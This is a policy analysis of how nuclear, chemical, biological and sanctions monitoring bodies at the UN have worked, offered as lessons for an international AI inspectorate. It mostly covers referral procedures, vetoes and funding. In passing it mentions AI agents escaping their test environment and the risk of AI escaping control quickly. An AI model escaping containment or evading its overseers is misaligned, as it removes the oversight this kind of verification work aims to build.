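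Findlay shows that support on the Board for finding a country in non-compliance fell with each contested case, from 31 votes in 1991 to 28 in 1993, 22 in 2005 and 17 in 2011. He takes this as strong evidence that the Board has become more political. But the cases also became less clear-cut. In 1991, Iraq had just lost a war and was under the Security Council's orders. By the 2011 vote on Syria, the suspected site was empty, and Syria said it had been related to missiles.

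The Board treated South Korea and Egypt more leniently, referring neither to the Security Council. In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium without telling the agency. Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and activities, some of them decades old. The Board voiced concern over South Korea and endorsed the Director General's critical report on Egypt.

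The quantities were tiny and both governments cooperated, which is a reasonable defense. But Pierre Goldschmidt, who then ran the agency's inspections, thought South Korea was plainly in non-compliance and that politics had helped protect it. The United States argued that South Korea's violation was not worth reporting to the Council, although it had been calling for Iran to be referred automatically. Deciding case by case gives the governors sensible flexibility, but a country they refer will ask why its rival's friends were not referred for their violations.

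### Iran since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Burkina Faso, China and Russia voted against (Murphy, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*, 2025). The finding concerned uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, which the agency had been investigating since 2018 (The Iran Primer, *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*). The Board's resolution (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025) did not refer Iran to the Security Council, because a referral required another vote (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*).

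On the day of the finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the inspectors planned to visit it on June 13. Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. The inspectors never got to the plant. By November 2026, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

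UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 without a referral from the Board. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, it included a procedure known as "snapback". Any government in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep it. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on August 28. On September 19, only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned on September 27, New York time.

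Snapback reversed the usual effect of the veto. Even if nine members had voted to keep the sanctions lifted, a single permanent member could have restored them with its veto. China and Russia accepted this in 2015, when they wanted the deal and did not know how it would turn out. They now deny that the sanctions are back in force, so the procedure could not make everyone comply. But it avoided a veto that would almost certainly have blocked new sanctions. States that want an AI agreement to penalize violations might also find it easier to agree on the penalties in advance, before anyone knows who will break the rules.

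Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in late June 2025. That autumn it agreed with the IAEA on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but it cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's Board passed another critical resolution (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new war with the United States and Israel broke out on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). In June 2026, the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to tell Iran to account for its enriched uranium and let inspectors check it (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026).

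On September 9, 2026, the IAEA Board of Governors asked Director General Rafael Grossi to report Iran to both the Security Council and the General Assembly. It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). China, Russia and Niger voted against it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because China and Russia joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis.

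Iran's foreign ministry said that the American and Israeli attacks caused what the Board called non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This objection is reasonable for access to the bombed sites, because the United States helped to bomb them and then co-sponsored a resolution that criticized Iran for keeping inspectors out. But it does not answer the finding about uranium traces, which the Board made before the attacks. The Board put both complaints in one referral, which made the older and better-founded one easier to dismiss.

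*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the last quarter before the Board's November meeting. They have been unable to verify Iran's most highly enriched uranium since June 2025. The agency estimates that Iran has 972 pounds of it, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Security Council has a formal referral, but the agency knows much less about Iran's nuclear program than it did before the finding.

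### Two clauses in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties. They meet in a Conference and elect a 41-member Executive Council. As at the IAEA, governments make the referrals, but the Convention gives both groups of governments a route to the UN:

- *Article VIII, paragraph 36*, applies to the Executive Council. It first consults the country concerned and may ask it to correct the problem by a certain date. In cases of "particular gravity and urgency", it must bring the matter directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council.
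- *Article XII, paragraph 4*, applies to the Conference, which must do the same in cases of "particular gravity".

These thresholds would suit an AI body. The technical organization would handle most breaches itself and could give governments time to fix them, reporting only the worst to the UN. The Executive Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members for substantive decisions, and no country has a veto. But the thresholds are worded loosely, and a divided Council could argue for months about whether a case was grave enough to report to the UN.

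The Convention also lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice. The Executive Council can block an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. This is probably the strongest inspection power in any global arms treaty, yet no country used it in the Convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection risks being publicly wrong and can expect a demand in return.

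### Syria and the joint investigation

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Convention the next month and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. On September 27, the OPCW's Executive Council set a timetable for destroying them. The Security Council made the timetable binding the same day, in resolution 2118, and asked the OPCW for monthly reports.

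Because the reports were monthly, problems reached the Council without anyone having to win a vote in The Hague each time. The first year's reports recorded progress, with Syria handing over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by June 2014. Later reports increasingly repeated the same gaps. Inspectors had raised 26 issues about whether Syria had declared everything, and ten years later 19 were still open. The Council received well over 100 reports, and its members mostly responded by restating their positions. A fixed schedule keeps a subject on the agenda, but it can also make an unresolved violation seem normal.

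Chemical attacks in Syria continued, many of them with chlorine. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but the mission had no mandate to determine who had used them. In August 2015, the Security Council therefore unanimously created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible.

In 2016, the joint investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard agent. Blaming both sides made the investigators harder to dismiss as a tool of the Syrian government's enemies. But in February 2017, China and Russia vetoed sanctions over the government's attacks.

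In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate on October 24, two days before their report on the attack came out. The investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible, partly because the sarin's chemistry matched material from the government's stockpile. Russia correctly objected that they had not visited the town. This was a real weakness, although they had stayed away because it was dangerous. Russia vetoed two more extensions on November 16 and 17, and the investigation closed.

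In June 2018, the parties to the Convention then turned to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto, and a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the organization's own staff identify attackers in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. Its first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Later reports covered an attack in Saraqib, a mustard gas attack by Islamic State, and a 2018 chlorine attack in Douma that killed 43 people.

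In response to these findings, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in the 2017 attacks, and Syria missed the deadline. In April 2021, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. It had never done this to a member before. The Security Council took no comparable action because Russia still protected Syria there.

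The 2018 move preserved the investigation, though it could not produce sanctions. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Syria's new government promised to cooperate with the inspectors, who had a decade of records to work from. This is an argument for placing AI investigators outside the Security Council. A veto could still block the response, but the evidence would remain available to a new government or a court.

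### Accusations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* recounts how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly out of concern for companies' confidential information. AI companies would raise the same concern.

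Under Article VI, a country that suspects another of breaking the Convention can complain to the Security Council, which may start an investigation. Russia was the first to use this article, accusing the United States of running military biological programs in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied the accusation. The Convention's parties held a special meeting in September 2022 but could not agree on a conclusion. On October 24, Russia sent its complaint to the Security Council and proposed a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate.

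On November 2, China and Russia voted for the proposal, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal was seven votes short of passing, so the three votes against did not count as vetoes. UN disarmament officials had told the Council that they knew of no such weapons programs, but that they had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

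Russia had a poor case, but even a good one would have been hard to prove, because Russia supplied the evidence itself and the proposed investigators would have represented Russia, the United States and 13 other governments. Inspectors would have helped the United States as well, because they could have visited the laboratories and reported what they found. Without them, people inclined to believe Russia had no independent account to change their minds. Accusations about secret AI projects would currently face much the same problems.

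The UN does have a separate way to investigate the alleged *use* of biological weapons. Under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed in 1988, any member state can ask for an investigation of a suspected attack with chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The Secretary-General can then send experts and use laboratories from lists that governments have nominated, without needing a Security Council vote.

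The Mechanism's best-known investigation was in Syria in 2013, before the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Syrian government requested it in March, after an attack near Aleppo, but argued with the UN about access for months. The experts reached Damascus on August 18, three days before the Ghouta attack. They took samples, interviewed survivors and reported on September 16 that they had found clear and convincing evidence of sarin. They had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets, but they published the likely flight paths of some.

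This was very fast, largely because the experts happened to be nearby. The five-month wait before that better indicates what the Secretary-General can do when a government hesitates. The Mechanism has never investigated a biological attack. It also doesn't cover laboratories only suspected of developing weapons, so it would not have settled Russia's complaint.

A similar list of AI experts would cost little to maintain and could be ready long before states agreed to create an inspectorate. It would suit incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, where the harm has already occurred and the victim wants an investigation, but it would do little about a dangerous model that nobody had used yet.

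### What this record means for an "IAEA for AI"

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, uses the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia to argue that supporters of an AI inspectorate should not expect too much from it. He thinks inspectors provide valuable information, but that enforcement depends on the major powers, whose positions change. For example, the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 although the inspectors' reports showed that Iran was still complying. The IAEA's founders had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Wasil doubts that countries agree enough about the dangers of AI to create a similar body.

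The cases mostly support his view. No permanent member was willing to shield Iraq, Libya or, in 2006, Iran, and the Council either acted or had no need to. Russia shielded Syria, China shielded North Korea for many years, and both now shield Iran. The quality of the evidence mattered less than this protection. Iran's 2006 referral led to sanctions even though it contained no proof of a bomb. The Khan Shaykhun investigators had a chemical match, but a veto followed their findings.

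Wasil overstates the OPCW's powers when he writes that it can remove a member. Article VIII of the Convention rules this out, so the OPCW can at most suspend a country's rights. This is probably for the best, because an expelled country would no longer have to admit inspectors. What he writes about Russia is better supported. The United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and the OPCW has since found a riot-control agent in samples from the front line, but it has not formally determined who used it.

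Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considered the same model in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written while Israel was bombing Iran. He agrees that inspectors cannot settle a conflict between governments, and points out that Israel bombed Iran even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country. He still favors an AI inspectorate. Almost nobody wants AI to escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so he thinks governments might accept minimum standards and audits of everyone with very large amounts of computing power. He also thinks the supply chain for AI chips would be easier to monitor than the nuclear one.

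Wasil and Brundage disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want verification, and neither expects it to replace diplomacy. But nearly all of Wasil's examples are governments that broke the rules, which makes inspection look weaker than it is, because countries that let the IAEA in, satisfy the inspectors and calm their neighbors don't become case studies.

Brundage raises the harder problem of time. Nuclear negotiators use "breakout time" to mean the period a country would need to build a weapon once it had decided to. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year, which gave inspectors time to notice and governments time to respond. Brundage thinks the equivalent for some dangerous changes to an AI system could be hours or even minutes, though he stresses that nobody knows.

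If he is right about even some of them, the IAEA's referral procedure would be far too slow to copy unchanged. Its fastest referrals took two months, and those involved a defeated or cooperative government. The head of an AI body would need the authority to warn the Security Council within hours, as Grossi did when the bombing of Iran began. The governors could vote later on whether anyone had broken a rule.

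## How have monitoring bodies created by the Council and the Assembly fared?

The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors work under their own treaties, so neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly can close their organizations. Both have set up other monitoring bodies themselves. Some began work within weeks, and the inspectors in Iraq had stronger powers than any arms treaty grants. But many Council bodies need regular renewal, which any permanent member can veto.

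The table includes one group outside the UN, which eleven governments formed after Russia ended the Council's monitoring of North Korea.

| Body | Founded by | Staff and money | Evidence | Regular reports | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), Iraq | Council resolution 687, 1991 | $25–30 million a year in cash, plus staff and equipment on loan | Inspections, suppliers' records, governments' intelligence | Every six months under a 1996 resolution | The Council replaced it in December 1999 |
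| UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), Iraq | Council resolution 1284, 1999 | UN employees; a share of Iraq's oil revenue | Much the same | Every three months | The Council closed it in June 2007 |
| Panel of experts on North Korea | Council resolution 1874, 2009 | Eight experts; UN budget | Governments, UN bodies, companies, open sources | Twice a year | Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024 |
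| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, North Korea | Eleven governments, October 2024 | The governments themselves | Their own information, companies, open sources | No fixed interval; three reports by September 2026 | Active |
| Monitoring team on ISIL and Al-Qaida | Council resolution 1526, 2004 | About ten experts; UN budget | Mostly governments' intelligence | Every six months | Active; mandate to June 2027 |
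| 1540 Committee | Council resolution 1540, 2004 | Council diplomats, with up to nine experts | States' reports on themselves | Once a year | Active; mandate to November 2032 |
| Investigative mechanism for Syria | Assembly resolution 71/248, 2016 | Donations at first, UN budget since 2020 | Witnesses, documents, videos, other investigators' files | Once a year, after more frequent early reports | Active |

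### Unlimited access in Iraq

At the end of the Gulf War, the Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under UNSCOM's supervision, while the IAEA handled the nuclear program. A UN chronology dates the first chemical inspection to June 9, 1991, just over two months after the Council's resolution.

The inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy any record, interview people, install monitoring equipment and take samples out of the country, according to the UN's history of UNSCOM. Iraq had agreed to this in writing, but it resisted from the start. In June 1991, its personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq did not accept long-term monitoring until late 1993, two years after the Council ordered it.

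Even with this access, the inspectors took four years to expose Iraq's biological weapons program. In April 1991, Iraq denied having one, according to CNN's *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. Inspectors visited its main production plant that year, but Iraq passed it off as a civilian factory. Much of the evidence against this story came from foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had bought tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to the program in July 1995, but it admitted to filling weapons with the bacteria and toxins only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected that August.

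In 1996 the Council required both Iraq and the exporting country to notify the inspectors of any sale of equipment that could have a military use. Inspectors then checked the goods where Iraq was using them. An AI inspectorate could track AI chip sales in much the same way, because a shipment would go unrecorded only if both the buyer and the seller hid it.

### Borrowed staff and the spying charge

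UNSCOM's cash came mainly from frozen Iraqi assets and later from Iraqi oil sales. None came from member states' regular contributions to the UN. Governments also lent aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much as the cash budget. By the end of 1999, more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on its inspection teams.

This help made the inspections possible, but it also let governments use them for spying. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of this. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and had eavesdropped on Iraq's armed forces for three years without telling the commission. Iraq was therefore at least partly right, although it had begun obstructing the inspectors years before the eavesdropping.

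UNSCOM had already left Iraq by the time of the report. In December 1998 its chairman, Richard Butler, told the Council that Iraq was not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff, and the United States and Britain began bombing within hours. Iraq never let UNSCOM return. The close timing of the withdrawal and the bombing would have made it hard to persuade Iraq that the inspectors were independent, even without the spying.

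The Council took a year to agree on a replacement. According to the Washington Institute, the United States helped soften a British and Dutch proposal to meet French and Russian concerns, but France, Russia and China still abstained. The new commission, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN staff and received 0.8% of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return.

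AI auditors would probably need a similar rule. Most people who can test a frontier model work for a developer, a government or an organization close to one of them. A Chinese company would have good reason to ask whether an American engineer on loan to the UN was reporting only to the UN. Permanent staff would help, but the UN would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

### What the inspectors said in early 2003

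UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM's had left. By March 18, 2003, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Blix and the IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei briefed the Council repeatedly while the United States and Britain argued for war.

The invasion made it possible to check what they had said. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country, published its main report in 2004. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led the group by then.

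| Subject | What the inspectors told the Council | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No evidence that Iraq had revived its program; documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic | The program ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical weapons | A few empty munitions, but thousands of old bombs unaccounted for | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; only old remnants were left |
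| Biological weapons | Signs that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared, without convincing proof of destruction | Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s |
| Missiles | One type exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq had begun to destroy it | Iraq had worked on missiles beyond the limit |

The inspectors were right about what they had seen. Their open questions about chemical and biological weapons were reasonable, because Iraq had destroyed much of its stock in secret and kept little good proof that it had done so. But American and British leaders treated the missing material as evidence of hidden weapons. Blix had warned on February 14 against jumping to that conclusion, though he said he could not rule out that such weapons existed.

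AI auditors would often face the same difficulty. A company that says it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model may, like Iraq, be unable to prove it. The auditors could confirm that a particular server no longer holds the model, but they could not check every device that might hold a copy.

On March 7, Blix told the Council that the remaining work would take months. The United States and Britain failed to win enough support for a second resolution, probably in part because of the inspectors' reports, but invaded on March 20 anyway. A permanent member can still act without the Council's approval, even when accurate reports have helped to prevent that approval.

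UNMOVIC never went back to Iraq, but it lasted another four years. According to UNMOVIC, its staff compiled a history of Iraq's weapons programs from databases, images, inspection reports and Iraqi documents. The 1999 resolution had set no end date, so the Council needed a new resolution to close the commission. It adopted one in June 2007, with Russia abstaining.

### Fifteen years of watching North Korea

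The experts on North Korea had far less access than UNSCOM. They could not inspect the country, so they tracked its ships, money and weapons elsewhere. From June 2009 to April 2024, they gathered information from governments, UN bodies and others, according to the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation/Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025). The Secretary-General appointed all eight experts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*.

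Sometimes they could examine physical evidence. In April 2024, three of them went to Ukraine to look at debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv, and reported that it was a North Korean ballistic missile. Russia would have found it easier to dismiss an investigation by Ukraine alone.

By then Russia had ended the panel. On March 28, 13 Council members voted to extend its mandate for a year, China abstained and Russia used its veto, the UN's record of the meeting shows. The Council had renewed the mandate unanimously for 14 years. Before the vote, Russia called the panel a weapon that served the West, and said it printed biased information and relied on newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. Afterwards, the American delegate said Russia had acted because the experts had begun to report on its violations. Russia replied that Western governments wanted to use the panel to spread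 unfounded accusations against Russia.

Some of the evidence may well have been weak, because the experts could not inspect North Korea. But South Korea's delegate said that Russia had tied the renewal to a one-year limit on the whole sanctions regime. If so, the quality of the photographs was unlikely to have been Russia's main concern. Malta's delegate added that the draft already kept the experts' midterm report confidential, so this concession had not been enough.

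Russia could not end the sanctions themselves with its veto, because the Council had imposed them without an end date. The committee of diplomats that oversees them also continues, but without the experts who gathered its evidence. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Council had still not agreed on who would chair the committee that year.

North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports have since rebounded, according to a South Korean human rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The group links the rebound to the absence of UN oversight. The timing is consistent with that, but the trade runs through China and Russia, which might have tolerated it even if the UN experts had still been monitoring it.

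### Eleven governments take over

In October 2024, the Council's three Western permanent members (the United States, the United Kingdom and France) formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) with Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Its steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). The team's three reports cover North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, its cybercrime and IT workers, and its laborers abroad.

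The team may in some respects have more information than the UN's experts did, because its members run large intelligence services and can decide together what to release. For the report on cybercrime, they also used information from private companies. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls that report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations.

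The team knows less about countries that won't cooperate. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 laborers in at least 17 countries. Most of the uncertainty concerns China, which is not a member of the team and has an estimated 20,000 to 70,000 of these laborers.

The team warned 35 countries before publishing the report, and included replies that contained substantive new information or described action taken. This is a sensible practice for any auditor because it gives a government a chance to correct a mistake or send the workers home before the accusation becomes public.

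The team's larger weakness is its limited acceptance. Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea called the team a "ghost group" backed by the United States. North Korea's rejection means little, since it would reject any monitor. It matters more that some Council members, according to Security Council Report, seem to think the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate. Security Council Report suggests that the team could gain credibility by admitting more members and explaining how it works.

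The team's supporters do act on its work. In October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union drew attention to its findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But these governments already opposed North Korea's program. The Council had agreed to employ the experts who wrote the UN panel's reports, so it was harder for China and Russia to treat those reports as the work of a rival alliance.

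A group of willing governments could audit AI on the same basis without waiting for the Council. If the United States joined, the group might have access to many of the leading laboratories. It would have much less access to Chinese companies, and China would probably treat its findings as it treats the MSMT's.

### A panel that had no experts

The Council's panel on Iran shows that a mandate is of little use without appointments. The old panel legally returned along with the UN sanctions in September 2025, but the Council never appointed its members because appointments required consensus. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

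Russia again argued that the Council had no legal basis for discussing the matter, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The "snapback" procedure had bypassed the veto on sanctions, but it gave nobody the power to appoint experts over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI agreement with automatic penalties would also need a rule for choosing the auditors, such as letting the Secretary-General appoint them.

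### Reporting on terrorists

The Council also monitors threats that do not come from a particular state. Its team on Islamic State (ISIL) and Al-Qaida has worked since 2004, far longer than either commission on Iraq. The Council last renewed the team's mandate in 2024, unanimously and for three years.

The team reports every six months to the Council committee that oversees sanctions on the two groups. The Secretary-General also gives the Council a broader report on ISIL twice a year, and the Council has asked him to attach the team's latest report, according to the UN. In 2015, the Council had asked for his reports every four months. It met to discuss the 22nd on February 4, 2026, according to Security Council Report's *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), and the 23rd followed on July 31.

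Regular reports give terrorism a route to the Council that AI lacks. Members can discuss terrorism without waiting for an attack or for a sympathetic president to put it on the agenda, and they can follow changes that no single incident would reveal. Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* summarizes the team's mid-2026 assessment that the threat was broadly stable, but worse in the Sahel and South Asia.

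The team has few independent ways to check what it hears. Its experts travel and interview officials, but much of their information comes from national intelligence services. The reports often attribute a claim only to unnamed "Member States", so readers may be unable to tell whether it comes from a well-informed neighbor or a government trying to discredit its rival.

The arrangement has lasted largely because all five permanent members regard ISIL as an enemy. A similar arrangement could work well for monitoring terrorists who use AI, since the same governments would want to share what they knew. It would be harder to sustain if the experts began to describe failures at OpenAI or DeepSeek, because some permanent members depend on AI companies for economic growth.

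### When states report on themselves

The 1540 Committee oversees the resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from private groups. All but eight of the UN's 193 members have sent it at least one report on their laws and controls, according to the Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025).

The figure overstates how well the system works, because a country counts after a single report. By August 2025, the committee had received 539 reports, an average of about three per reporting country in 21 years. Only two countries had sent additional information since the previous briefing in March 2024. Countries also decide what a report should contain, because the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* set no template or specific requirements.

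A report may therefore describe a good law that nobody enforces. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that officials at a forum on export controls in Manila in March 2026 said a system could no longer be judged only by its licensing procedures and lists of controlled goods, and also had to work in practice. AI was among the technologies they discussed. The 1540 Committee can ask for more information and help a government improve, but it has no inspectors to check whether a laboratory reported as guarded actually is.

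The committee has probably survived in part because it is not intrusive: every member can support a body that offers training and rarely embarrasses anyone. The Council first gave it a two-year mandate, later extended the mandate by ten years, and in 2022 renewed it until November 2032.

Even so, the committee's diplomats tightly control its experts. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Any committee member can block a proposal by the experts. The United States wanted less oversight of the experts and complained that one member's opposition had kept them from attending regional meetings. Russia insisted that the committee direct them strictly.

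Self-reporting would be an easy way to learn which countries have any rules for AI developers. A fixed questionnaire and a deadline for updates would make it more useful. Self-reporting would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were escaping their test environment, because the American government did not know either.

### The Assembly's mechanism for Syria

In May 2014, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court. The Assembly, which could not make the referral itself, voted in December 2016 to create the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism for Syria to preserve evidence for other courts. Liechtenstein led the proposal, which passed by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions.

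The mechanism collects and analyzes evidence of the most serious crimes by all sides and prepares files for prosecutors, but it cannot charge or try anyone. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers, because only states or the Council could create a body that does a prosecutor's work. Supporters answered that the Assembly was not exercising power over Syria, since the mechanism could not compel anyone to do anything. Their argument seems better, and it also explains why the Assembly could create the body without Syria's consent.

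Syria kept the investigators out for eight years, so they relied on refugees, Syrian campaigners, leaked documents, videos and the files of other UN investigators. Prosecutors in more than a dozen countries have asked the investigators for help. The mechanism's head was able to visit Damascus within weeks of Assad's fall, and by then the investigators had built an archive.

The General Assembly's investigative mechanism for Syria was first funded by voluntary contributions, which made planning difficult and left it dependent on governments that mostly opposed Assad. The Assembly moved it to the UN's regular budget in 2020, over Russian and Syrian objections.

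An Assembly body for AI could preserve logs from incidents and interview former employees in the same way. This would work best where victims or whistleblowers had good evidence. But a company's test results and model weights rarely reach outsiders, whereas the Syrian war left millions of witnesses and a great many videos.

The mechanism's reports to the Assembly also describe its progress and needs, while it gives the detailed evidence to prosecutors in confidence. The mechanism is therefore a better model for gathering evidence than for referring findings to the UN.

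### What determined survival

#### How the mandate ends

The main difference between these bodies is whether they close when the Council cannot agree. UNMOVIC had no end date, so it stayed open until the Council voted to close it. The panel on North Korea had to be renewed every year, so it closed when the Council failed to renew it. A permanent member can therefore use its veto to keep a body with no end date open or to end one that needs renewal.

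An AI body created by the Council would be safer without an end date, but the United States and China might refuse to create one on those terms. A long first mandate, or a rule that the body continues unless the Council votes to end it, could be a reasonable compromise.

The Council renewed the panel on North Korea 14 times without a veto, and it has renewed the monitoring team on ISIL every time its mandate has come up since 2004. A renewal date alone therefore does not end a monitoring body, but it puts the body at risk when a permanent member wants the work to stop.

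#### Whose conduct is under examination

China and Russia had good relations with North Korea for most of the panel's existence, yet they kept voting to renew it. Russia changed its vote after it had begun buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, which the panel was then investigating. Russia presumably also wanted to protect an ally, but that had not been enough to change its vote before.

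The case suggests a particular danger for AI auditors, because American and Chinese developers would be among their main subjects from the start. Either government might have a reason to end the work as soon as it produced an unwelcome finding. The 1540 Committee avoids this danger by asking all countries about their laws and accusing none of them, but auditors who had to reach findings could not avoid it so easily.

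#### Who pays and who appoints

Iraq's money gave the inspectors there a fairly secure income because the Council controlled the accounts. A compulsory levy on AI companies could do the same for AI auditors, but voluntary payments would not, since a company could stop paying after a bad report.

The regular UN budget depends less on any one company, but the United States and China are together responsible for about 42% of it. Although neither country can veto the budget in the Assembly, late payment by either could cause a cash shortage.

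Appointments can matter as much as money. The Iran panel had a legal mandate for a year and produced nothing because the Council had to agree on every expert. The Syria mechanism avoided this problem because the Secretary-General appoints its head and its staff are UN employees. If the Assembly created an AI body on that model, no permanent member could veto its renewal or appointments, though the body would still lack a right of entry.

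## Whom would the auditors examine, and what evidence could they get?

The auditors could examine how well each government supervises its own AI companies, or they could examine the companies directly, along with their models and data centers. Governments would probably accept audits of their supervision more readily, because they already accept such audits in aviation. Only audits of the companies could produce direct evidence about a particular model. Outside testers already examine some frontier models and companies, mostly at the companies' invitation.

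### Examining governments: the aviation model

ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, audits national regulators and leaves them to inspect airlines. The audit program has been compulsory since 1999 and covers all 193 ICAO members.

The auditors work through several hundred *protocol questions*, each about a single duty. A question might be whether the regulator has enough trained inspectors, or whether it checks an airline's maintenance before certifying it. The auditors read documents and interview officials, and they may visit a few airlines or airports to see whether the regulator's records match what happens there. They then mark each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

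Every question belongs to one of eight *critical elements* of a working oversight system. All eight have a plausible equivalent in AI:

| Critical element | In aviation | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A law that gives the regulator its powers | A law that covers frontier developers |
| Regulations | Detailed rules for aircraft, crews and airports | Rules on testing, containment and the security of weights |
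| State system | A funded aviation authority | A funded AI regulator, separate from the ministry that promotes the industry |
| Qualified staff | Trained inspectors | People who can test frontier models |
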